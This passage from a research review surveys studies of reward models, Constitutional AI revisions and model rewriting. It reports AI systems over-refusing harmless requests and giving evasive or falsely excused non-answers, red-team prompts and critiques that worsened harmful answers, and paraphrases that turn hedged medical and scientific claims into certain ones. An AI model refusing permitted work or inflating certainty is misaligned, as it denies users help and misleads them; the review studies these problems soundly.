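They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Judges chose the more helpful and honest answer in one half of the dataset and the less harmful answer in the other. The model had an r² of 0.89 when trained on the first half alone, 0.77 on the second half alone, and 0.53 on both together, although the data did not indicate that there were two criteria.

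Using the spread can also make a score more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired each with one safe and one harmful response. A standard reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of cases. A second version of their method did so in 32.1% of cases when they used its average prediction, but in 13.4% when they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, 2 points below the standard model's.

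A wide spread can be a sign that criteria conflict, but it doesn't identify which ones. Judges who disagree about a single attribute would also produce a wide spread.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in the same neurons

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) uses the same Anthropic data to examine the conflict inside reward models. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models, based on six models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. They trained a third on the helpfulness comparisons, a third on the harmlessness comparisons and a third on both. The table shows how often the reward models scored the right answer higher on four sets of comparisons.

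| Training data | Refusing is right | Answering is right | Ordinary requests | Wrong answer looks helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 8% | 92% | 87% | 23% |
| Harmlessness only | 97% | 12% | 18% | 74% |
| Both | 84% | 58% | 88% | 21% |

The first two columns show how much training on a single criterion can distort a reward model's scores. A model trained only on harmlessness would usually reward a revision that replaced a good answer with a refusal, as edit C nearly does. Training on both criteria produced a compromise that did worse in each case than the better of the two single-criterion models.

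In the last column, the helpfulness-only models scored the misleading answer higher more than three quarters of the time, and adding the harmlessness data did not help. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the harmlessness-only models' 74% as a sign that they are robust to such answers. But those models also scored the worse answer higher for 82% of ordinary requests, so they may just have given lower scores to answers that looked helpful.

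Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention, the share of comparisons that the mixed model got right out of those that at least one specialist got right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This standard is demanding because two specialists that always disagree will between them get every two-way comparison right, which makes retention equal to the mixed model's accuracy. This nearly happened on comparisons where refusing was right, where retention and accuracy were both 84%.

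To find the source of the conflict, they identified the most active 10% of neurons in each specialist. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

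The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. A task scored +1 if both copies moved performance in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the two objectives seem to compete for the same neurons there. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons. Larger reward models may have more capacity to represent the two objectives separately.

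### Measuring one attribute by rewriting twice

None of these methods directly measures what a reward model does when an edit changes one attribute. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a method that does. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect of an attribute on the reward R:

ATE = average of R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))

Here x is the prompt, and y(1) and y(0) are two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they have the attribute.

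The simplest approach is to compare the average reward of answers that have the attribute with that of answers that don't. But the two groups may differ in other ways. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, the penalty for typos will look like a penalty for negative sentiment.

A better approach is to have a language model rewrite each answer so that only the attribute changes, and compare the rewrite with the original. This is still biased, because the model also changes other things. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, corrects typos almost every time, whatever it is told to change. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the attribute plus the effect of a general clean-up.

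RATE removes the clean-up by rewriting twice.

1. If an answer has the attribute, the rewriter removes it, and then rewrites the result to restore it. If an answer lacks the attribute, the rewriter adds it and then removes it.
2. The reward model scores both rewrites.
3. The program subtracts the score of the rewrite without the attribute from the score of the rewrite with it, and ignores the original.
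4. The average of these differences over all answers is the estimate.

For an answer y that starts with the attribute, the difference is

δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

where Re(y, 0) is a rewrite of y without the attribute and Re(y, 1) a rewrite with it. Both terms come from the rewriter, so both include its habits.

The method rests on two assumptions. The rewriter's off-target changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and the reward must be a sum of two parts, f for the target attribute and everything the rewriter leaves alone, and g for what it changes by accident. The expected difference is then

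[f(1) + average g] − [f(0) + average g] = f(1) − f(0)

which is the true effect. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the estimate is correct on average and becomes more precise as the sample grows.

#### A worked example

To test the method on a case with a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model's score should depend on the typos but not on the first letter. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o was asked to make it begin with a consonant. It dropped the "It" but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o was then asked to make the result begin with a vowel again, it put the "It" back, and the score stayed at −5.6.

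Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model gave lower scores to responses that start with a vowel. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Over the whole dataset, the first two methods became more biased as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

#### What RATE found

In real reward models, the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the simple comparison suggested, and the effect of sentiment was larger. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. NCSOFT designed one model to correct several biases, including length. By RATE's estimate, the model had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity. ArmoRM's correction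 carries a similar risk, because it removes the correlation with length whether or not length caused the higher ratings.

The paper's examples suggest that these reward models may instead be rewarding a general clean-up that has little to do with the requested change. ArmoRM scored a short, casual explanation of the controls in shooting games at 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite brought the score down only to 0.147, so most of the gain remained after the extra length was removed. This is one of eight randomly chosen answers printed in the paper. Averaged over all eight, the apparent effect of length is 0.019 when the originals are compared with their rewrites, and 0.002 when the first rewrites are compared with the second. All four answers that started short scored higher after being lengthened and then shortened than they had at the start, but two of the four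 long ones scored lower after the reverse. Eight answers are too few for a firm estimate.

Reber and colleagues didn't test hedging, and RATE's assumptions could fail for it. Removing hedges tends to shorten a text and adding them tends to lengthen it, so the off-target changes would depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second assumption would fail if a reward model penalised a mistake more heavily in a confident answer than in a cautious one. The method also needs an attribute that every text can have. When GPT-4o had to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

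#### Training on controlled rewrites

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses rewrites to train a reward model rather than test one. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To stop it from also learning to reward incidental changes, such as length, the researchers pair answers with an unrelated question and label them as ties. Since neither answer helps with that question, the reward model learns that their other differences should not affect the reward.

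The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on its safety comparisons by up to 13.2%. It assumes that true quality depends only on the listed attributes, and it treats features such as formatting as distractions. An attribute missing from the list, such as appropriate caution, could therefore lose its influence on the score.

### When preference labels favour false answers

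Better training cannot fully compensate for labels from raters who prefer the wrong answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who prefers a confident, descriptive answer naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the single word "Canberra". The paper cites earlier research for this tendency and doesn't measure it. The 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 suggests that careful raters are less easily misled, though a rater who believes a fluent falsehood will rate it as both correct and helpful.

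Chaduvula and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They trained seven open models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then rated the factuality of the models' answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted any answer below 5 as a hallucination, meaning it had noticeable factual errors. The last column shows their own method, F-DPO.

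| Model | Before training | After DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Hallucination rose in five of the seven models after ordinary DPO. However, the researchers had added artificial false answers to the data and changed the balance of true and false answers, so the increases don't show how common the bias is in ordinary preference data.

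F-DPO begins with a label for each answer, h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, the program swaps them. If both are true or both are false, the original preference stands. The second change gives extra force to pairs in which a true answer beats a false one. Ordinary DPO minimises

−log σ(β × m)

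where σ is the function that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a gap into a probability, β is a constant, and m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. For a true answer paired with a false one, F-DPO replaces m with m − λ. The model then has to shift further by λ to reach the same loss. The main experiments set λ to 100.

On Qwen2.5-14B, swapping labels reduced the rate after DPO from 8.0% to 3.6%, the λ term alone to 3.2%, and the two together to 0.8%. But Gemma 2 2B still hallucinated more than it had before any of this training, and Qwen3-8B, which improved most, became slightly less helpful.

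GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could have scored well by learning its mistakes. On a sample, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings. TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, provided a more independent check. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on it fell from 50.0% to 47.2% after DPO, but reached 58.5% after F-DPO.

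F-DPO's main weakness for revisions is its yes-or-no label, which Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge cannot show that a caveat is missing. If the tablets really are causing the user's dizziness, edits A and B are both factual, so F-DPO would keep the judge's original preference, which could easily be for the more polished edit A.

### Whether better benchmark scores mean less bias

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested whether a higher score also means less social bias. They evaluated 27 models, 24 of which had published RewardBench results.

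RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on questions of safety, morality and ethics. Higher-scoring models were also more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37, which could be chance). On a second test of gender bias, the correlation was close to zero (−0.09).

A single bias score can hide these differences. In one test, a reward model scores two continuations of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, one of the highest scorers on RewardBench, scored the contradicting version higher 49% of the time overall, which looks neutral. The figure was 60% for religion and 57% for race, but 42% for professions and 36% for gender, so opposite biases nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

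Another test compares sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, much like a very small edit. Skywork's model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while ArmoRM favoured each version almost equally often. ArmoRM's even result was poor evidence of how it would do on the test with continuations, where it favoured the gender stereotype 67% of the time, more than any of the other four models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely.

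Reward models that avoid stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. Four of the five models preferred a relevant but stereotypical sentence to an irrelevant one in at least 87% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, avoided stereotypes most strongly but chose the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text reduced that to 13%, so much of the apparent trade-off came from the wording of the test. The same kind of instruction reduced Skywork's preference for male pronouns from 73% to 61%.

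Even the encouraging results for race and religion may not reflect progress on RewardBench. They came largely from differences between families of models, such as those built on Llama 3 and on older models. Within a family, models with higher RewardBench scores were no better at avoiding racial or religious stereotypes.

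## Revisions for harmlessness and their cost in helpfulness

Edit C made the dizziness answer safer by removing most of its advice. In 2022, Bai and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in real answers when they had a model revise its own replies to be less harmful. They used hostile prompts, so some of the help removed was help a model should withhold. Later studies have had mixed success in separating this from help a model should give.

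### How Constitutional AI revises an answer

Bai and colleagues started with a model they had trained on human feedback for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. They gave it 182,831 red-team prompts, which are messages meant to provoke a harmful answer. People had written 42,496 of these, and a language model had written the other 140,335.

1. The model answers the prompt. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app, which it had made up.
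2. The program draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle consists of a request for a critique and a request for a revision. Many of them cover harm in general, and others target particular kinds.
3. The model criticises its answer. In the wifi case, it objected that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
4. The model rewrites the answer. The new version advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble.
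5. The program draws another principle and repeats steps 2 to 4, until there are four revisions.

The researchers later trained a model on the revisions from all four rounds, without using scores to filter out any that were no better than the one before.

In the samples examined, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later revisions changed less. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models scored almost as well for harmlessness when they revised without writing a critique first, which suggests that they were mostly responding to the general request for a harmless answer.

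### One set of revisions, three scores

Bai and colleagues scored the first answers and all four revisions with three preference models, one trained on human comparisons of harmlessness, one on comparisons of helpfulness, and one on both sets. With each revision, the harmlessness and combined scores rose, while the helpfulness score fell.

Anyone who had seen only the mixed score would have concluded that every round improved the answers. Nobody had decided how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in harmlessness, because the mixed score is not a weighted sum. The training data probably determined that trade-off. Human judges had compared answers for harmlessness in conversations where they were trying to provoke the model, and for helpfulness in separate conversations. A preference model trained on both sets can learn to reward harmlessness whenever a prompt looks hostile, and every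 prompt in this test was hostile. Similarly, Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed reward models usually favoured a refusal where refusing was right.

The mixed score may also have risen for some revisions that made answers less helpful. When Anthropic collected the comparisons, it asked workers only to choose the more harmless answer, and few answers are more harmless than a stock reply such as "I can't answer that." Bai and colleagues suspect that their mixed preference models learned to reward evasiveness as a result.

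They also warn that preference scores become less well calibrated as they rise, so a gap between two high scores is a poor guide to how often people would prefer one answer to the other. This makes the size of the later gains uncertain. Part of the fall in helpfulness may come from correct refusals, which scorers trained only on helpfulness, like Tanwar and Atanasova's, often mark down.

The researchers responded in two ways to the concern that the revisions made answers less helpful. First, they said the revisions were rarely evasive, because the model engaged with sensitive topics instead of shutting the conversation down. They based this on reading examples and gave no count. Second, they said they had preserved helpfulness by adding to the training data two of the original model's answers to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts. This helps the model trained on the revisions but does not make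 the revised answers themselves more helpful. Crowdworkers still found the resulting model less helpful than two models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so the revisions may not be the cause.

### Wanted and unwanted losses

*Useless but Safe?* (2026) distinguishes intentional safety from unintentional loss of usefulness, and tests whether a model becomes helpful again once a user explains that their purpose is harmless. The same distinction applies to revisions. Making an answer less helpful is desirable if the revision removes content that would have helped someone do harm, but not if it removes harmless content the user could have used.

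One prompt in *Constitutional AI* is a request for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first answer gave tips on timing and what to take. The first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks and assistance programmes for anyone who couldn't afford groceries. A helpfulness scorer might well prefer the tips, but the revision is meant to remove that kind of help.

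In the later rounds of the same example, the model kept revising even though there was little left to fix. The second critique called the answer perfect, but the model rewrote it anyway. The fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the prompt suggested that a child was involved. The fourth revision no longer mentioned that theft is against the law.

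Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, and included an example in which revision made an answer less helpful. A user asked which bank robbers were the most effective and got away with it. The model began a list with John Dillinger. When it critiqued its answer, it found nothing offensive but objected that the question hinted at admiration for criminals. The printed revision opens with a condemnation of crime instead of the list. Listing names that anyone can find in an encyclopedia endangers nobody. A more useful revision would have corrected the list, because Dillinger did not get away with his robberies and federal agents shot him dead in 1934.

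In the next stage of training, Zhang gave GPT-4o two new answers to the same question and asked which was less harmful. One condemned bank robbery, and the other declined to answer, claiming that the question would take an immense amount of research. GPT-4o chose the second. The preference data therefore reinforced the loss of helpfulness by rewarding an unhelpful and probably untrue excuse.

### When evasiveness lowers the safety rating

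If graders are told to penalise evasion, a harmlessness rating can also fall because an answer is unhelpful. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) found this in models trained by reinforcement learning, without critique and revision. They wanted to know whether a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a long list of principles.

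They trained one model on 97,706 AI comparisons made under that principle. They trained a second on those comparisons plus the same number of human comparisons about helpfulness. For a third, they combined the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary harmlessness principles, as in the original method.

Without helpfulness data, the first model became evasive. The researchers asked each model what it would do if others wanted to take away something essential to its survival. The first model replied that it was not designed to advise on such questions and recommended human experts. The second answered that it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

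Two measures of harm gave different results for the evasive model. For the first, crowdworkers compared pairs of answers and were told to penalise evasiveness if both were harmless. Halfway through training, the evasive model's harmlessness rating matched the third model's, but by the end it had fallen, along with the evasive model's helpfulness. For the second, a language model trained on human ratings predicted the harmfulness, from 0 to 4, of 256 answers to each of 64 red-team prompts. By that measure, the evasive model was the safest of the three.

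Kundu and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different notions of harmfulness. A developer who chose revisions by the 0-to-4 score would see no downside to evasion. The crowdworkers' rating also reflects evasiveness, so a drop could mean either more dangerous answers or more evasive ones.

### Replications on small models

In Zhang's replication, after training on revised answers and then on GPT-4o's choices, the model complied with 42% of the harmful requests in a red-teaming set, down from 71%. Its score on MT-Bench, which tests ordinary two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10.

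MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions, so Zhang's suggestion that the model lost points by declining toxic ones is unlikely to explain much of the drop. Most of the drop came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, while the first-turn score fell from 6.84 to 6.63. The model had also begun to repeat polite closing sentences over and over, which Zhang traces to repeated emojis in the revisions. Some of the loss may therefore come from this repetition rather than from caution.

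In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested the revision step by itself. They disabled the tendency to refuse in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then had the models revise their answers to 90 harmful prompts. The two models built on Llama became much less harmful. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little, mostly because their critiques missed the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer better. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but kept the harmful content and added a warning.

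Chacón Menke and Tan didn't score the helpfulness of the revisions, but while adjusting their prompts they found that models could flag and change answers that were already harmless. They prevented this by listing the kinds of harm to look for and telling the model to recommend a refusal only "if necessary".

### Statutory AI and its merged score

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu et al., 2026) replaces the constitution with criminal law. One model sorts each prompt into one or more of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination. The model under test answers the prompt, criticises its answer using matching articles from the French Penal Code, and revises it once. The researchers compared this method with four rounds of Constitutional AI's critique and revision on 1,000 adversarial prompts.

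Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded whether each final answer was still harmful. They also gave each method a comparison score of 0 or 1 on every prompt. The score is based first on reduced harm, and usefulness counts only if a revision has become much less relevant, for example because it is purely evasive. The table shows GPT-5's results for Statutory AI.

| Model revising its answers | Harmful before | Harmful after | Comparison score |
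|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 21.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

The reduction in harm is large, and Statutory AI left fewer harmful answers than the Constitutional AI revisions on all three models. But the last two columns add up to 100% in every row, and the same is true of the Constitutional AI results and the second judge's figures. If the judges had marked down some safe revisions for being useless, the comparison score would normally be lower than the share of safe answers. Either no safe revision was evasive enough to be marked down, or the judges scored harm and ignored usefulness. In both cases, the comparison score adds no information beyond the harm figures. By contrast, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports helpfulness separately, for safe answers only.

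The test was also unlikely to detect an unwanted loss, because it used only adversarial prompts. The revision instruction bans anything that could encourage harmful or illegal acts, even in fiction, which could easily spoil the answer to a harmless request for a crime story. Delage and colleagues did notice that some revisions in early trials sounded overly strict, almost rude. They added a demand for empathy to the instruction, which they say still needs testing on larger datasets.

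### Revising only when something is wrong

A simple way to avoid needless losses is to leave good answers alone. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model scores its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle and revises it only if any score is below 3. With a demanding set of twelve principles, this reduced the rate of violations from 7.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 47.3% to 13.3% for Claude Haiku 3.5. GPT-4.1 Mini kept the same accuracy on school mathematics and lost less than 2 points on a test of general knowledge.

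Bell and colleagues also tried principles that GPT-4.1 Mini already followed well. Only 0.27% of ratings were violations before any revision. The rate was 0.20% with Reflect but 0.60% after one round of a procedure adapted from Self-Refine. Rates this low represent only a handful of cases, so the rise could be chance, though it fits the idea that unnecessary revision can make a good answer worse. The prompts in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) also instruct the model to first decide whether to revise or keep an answer, and to avoid over-correcting.

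Tests of mathematics and general knowledge don't measure whether a revised answer still gives users what they asked for. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks where to buy a gun for protection. The revision keeps the practical information but adds a passage on how different communities feel about guns. This passage satisfies a principle about cultural perspectives but makes the answer longer, even though another principle calls for concise answers.

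### Refusals of harmless requests

The clearest evidence of an unwanted loss of helpfulness comes from harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking where to shoot a good photo. Recent studies have mostly used these requests to test models trained on safety answers, so they measure the effect of revising answers only indirectly. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), ordinary safety fine-tuning raised the share of such requests that a model refused outright from 26.2% to 39.9% on a difficult test set.

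*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traced part of this over-refusal to the wording of the training answers. Kim and Kim had a language model edit 256 refusals of harmful requests in several ways. Some versions kept the stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") before the reasons for refusing, and others kept only the reasons. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each version, together with 1,024 ordinary answers. The table shows how often the trained models complied with requests from one harmless and two harmful test sets.

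| Safety answers in training | Harmless | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Deleting a stock refusal sentence from the training answers nearly doubled compliance with harmless requests but made the model slightly less safe. A model trained with the sentence refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained on reasons alone gave instructions. A polite opening that contained no refusal caused much of the same loss in compliance, so repeating a template seems to matter as well as what it says. In another test, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to training answers whose prompts contained the word "shoot". Compliance with harmless requests containing that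 word fell from 88% to 72%, and compliance with most other requests changed less.

These edits show that a small change to safety answers can affect how a model treats requests not mentioned in those answers. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from rewriting 2.5% of a model's training answers as refusals. The model's scores on several safety tests rose, but its score on XSTest, which checks for over-refusal, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. However, rewriting the same answers to encourage compliance also reduced the XSTest score to 0.252, so the drop alone doesn't establish that the model refused too much.

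Mixing in helpful answers, as Bai and colleagues did, remains a common remedy, but its effect depends on which answers are used. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a model trained with helpful answers from an existing dataset refused 15.2% of harmless requests on XSTest. Replacing those answers with ones that the model had written itself and that had passed a check lowered the figure to 5.2%. Training on harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording reduced both over-refusal and unsafe answers, compared with training on refusals alone. Adding general helpful answers to that mixture reduced over-refusal further but made unsafe answers more common.

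## Edits for clarity, tone and caution that change what a text claims

People who ask for clearer or smoother wording usually expect the text's claims to stay the same. Edit A, made in response to such a request, turned a possible cause of dizziness into a definite one. Real models often make this kind of change when they paraphrase, simplify or correct a text. Some also alter quotations, add arguments or reverse a comparison.

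### Certainty distortion

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied certainty distortion, in which a rewrite meant to keep a claim's meaning changes how confidently the claim is stated. In the paper's opening example, a radiologist wrote that extra space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), among other possibilities. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence to say that the space was due to COPD. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that nobody had diagnosed.

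Another radiology report contained this sentence:

> The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size.

A model rewrote it as:

> The heart is a normal size.

"Top normal" means at the upper end of the normal range. The new sentence is much easier to read, but it omits the radiologist's caution and the borderline finding.

To measure such changes at scale, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini compare each original with its rewrite.

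1. The judge reads the two texts as Text A and Text B, with no sign of which is the original.
2. It looks for expressions of certainty in each, then decides which text states the main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B".
3. It repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If both verdicts point the same way but differ in strength, the program keeps the weaker one. If they point in opposite directions, it records a tie.
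4. The program converts the result to a score δ from −2 to 2, which is positive if the rewrite is more certain.

The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ, so a slight change counts as much as a clear one.

The judge compares texts because scoring them separately worked badly. An older classifier gave a certainty score of 0.997 to a sentence saying findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying they "strongly support" it. Both scores were so close to the maximum that they barely differed.

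Belem and colleagues checked the judge against 129 people, who compared 240 pairs of texts. The people often disagreed with each other, with agreement of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore at least as good as a typical annotator, but its verdict on any single pair can be wrong. For example, one radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model changed this to say that it was difficult to determine whether there was any. The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, but it is hard to see why. The results are more reliable as averages over hundreds of sentences.

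### How often certainty changes, and in which direction

The main experiment used 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, half of which the researchers chose because they contained a hedge or similar wording. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as New York Times reporting and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. The table shows how often the certainty changed.

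| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Certainty changed most often in news rewriting, where the request includes a change of style. Claude and Gemini often adopted phrases such as "Researchers have" and verbs such as "discovered", which present a result as established. Journalists write this way too, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because the same judge found a change of certainty in 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about these findings. This comparison is rough, since those writers may have had different information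 and aims. Plain paraphrasing gives no reason to change certainty, yet the models still changed it in 37.5% to 64% of scientific sentences.

For every model except Gemini, rewriting for patients changed certainty less often than paraphrasing did. This is mildly reassuring about medical simplification, but the measure covers only certainty, not whether patients would understand the new sentence or whether the model explained the finding correctly.

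Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both science and radiology. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often in science. In radiology, GPT-5.4-nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

Hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than confident ones, so the choice of sentences could explain some of this. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty original sentences. On science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also made about 20% of the already confident sentences more certain.

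Larger models did not solve the problem. In news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, but it was slightly higher with GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than with GPT-5.4-nano. About two thirds of GPT-5.4's changes made the claim less certain, so the bias towards confidence is common but does not appear in every model.

Random word choice does not explain the bias either. Models normally pick each word partly at random from the most likely candidates. When the researchers made them always pick the most likely word, distortion increased by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty.

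Paraphrasing a text repeatedly can distort it further. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. Most of the distortion in science texts came with the first paraphrase, but in radiology texts certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised it in 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five, while the share of sentences with lowered certainty barely grew. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per hundred words, so more were left for later paraphrases to remove.

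The effect was smaller when models worked on whole documents. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. In the abstracts, increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These results come from a more complicated version of the judge, which must first match each claim to its counterpart. The researchers have not compared this version with human judgments in the same way.

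Nobody has established why models strengthen claims when they revise text. Belem and colleagues found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between a model's view of a claim and the change it made, which is evidence against the idea that models strengthen claims they already accept. Training on preferences may instead favour decisive wording. They cite earlier research in which reward models and human preference data penalised expressions of uncertainty, though in answers to questions rather than in rewrites. If the same penalty applies to rewrites, dropping a hedge would raise a revision's score.

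### Telling the model to keep the certainty

To reduce distortion on the science tasks, Belem and colleagues added three instructions one after another: to keep the meaning, to add nothing unsupported, and to keep the original level of certainty. With all three, the average rate of distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites.

The first two instructions left the bias towards certainty in place. The third made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but about 40% of rewrites still made a claim more or less certain than its author had. A developer who looked only at the average change might wrongly conclude that the problem was gone. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each candidate rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change its certainty, but they did not test this.

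### Essays revised by their authors and by models

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked beyond changes in certainty to wider changes of meaning in 86 essays about self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from improving the essay in general to correcting only its grammar.

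The study compared the revisions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between an essay's embeddings before and after revision roughly measures how much the essay changed. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in various directions, while the models' revisions moved the essays further, mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays. The shift was largest when the models completed or expanded an essay, but it also appeared when they were allowed to make only minimal or grammatical changes.

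Embedding distance can show that models change essays more than the people who wrote them do, and that models make different essays more alike, but not which claims changed, or whether any did. An embedding also reflects vocabulary and style, so a shared shift could come from a more formal tone. The models did make the tone more formal. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. Conversely, deleting "perhaps" can change a claim a great deal while hardly moving the embedding of a whole essay.

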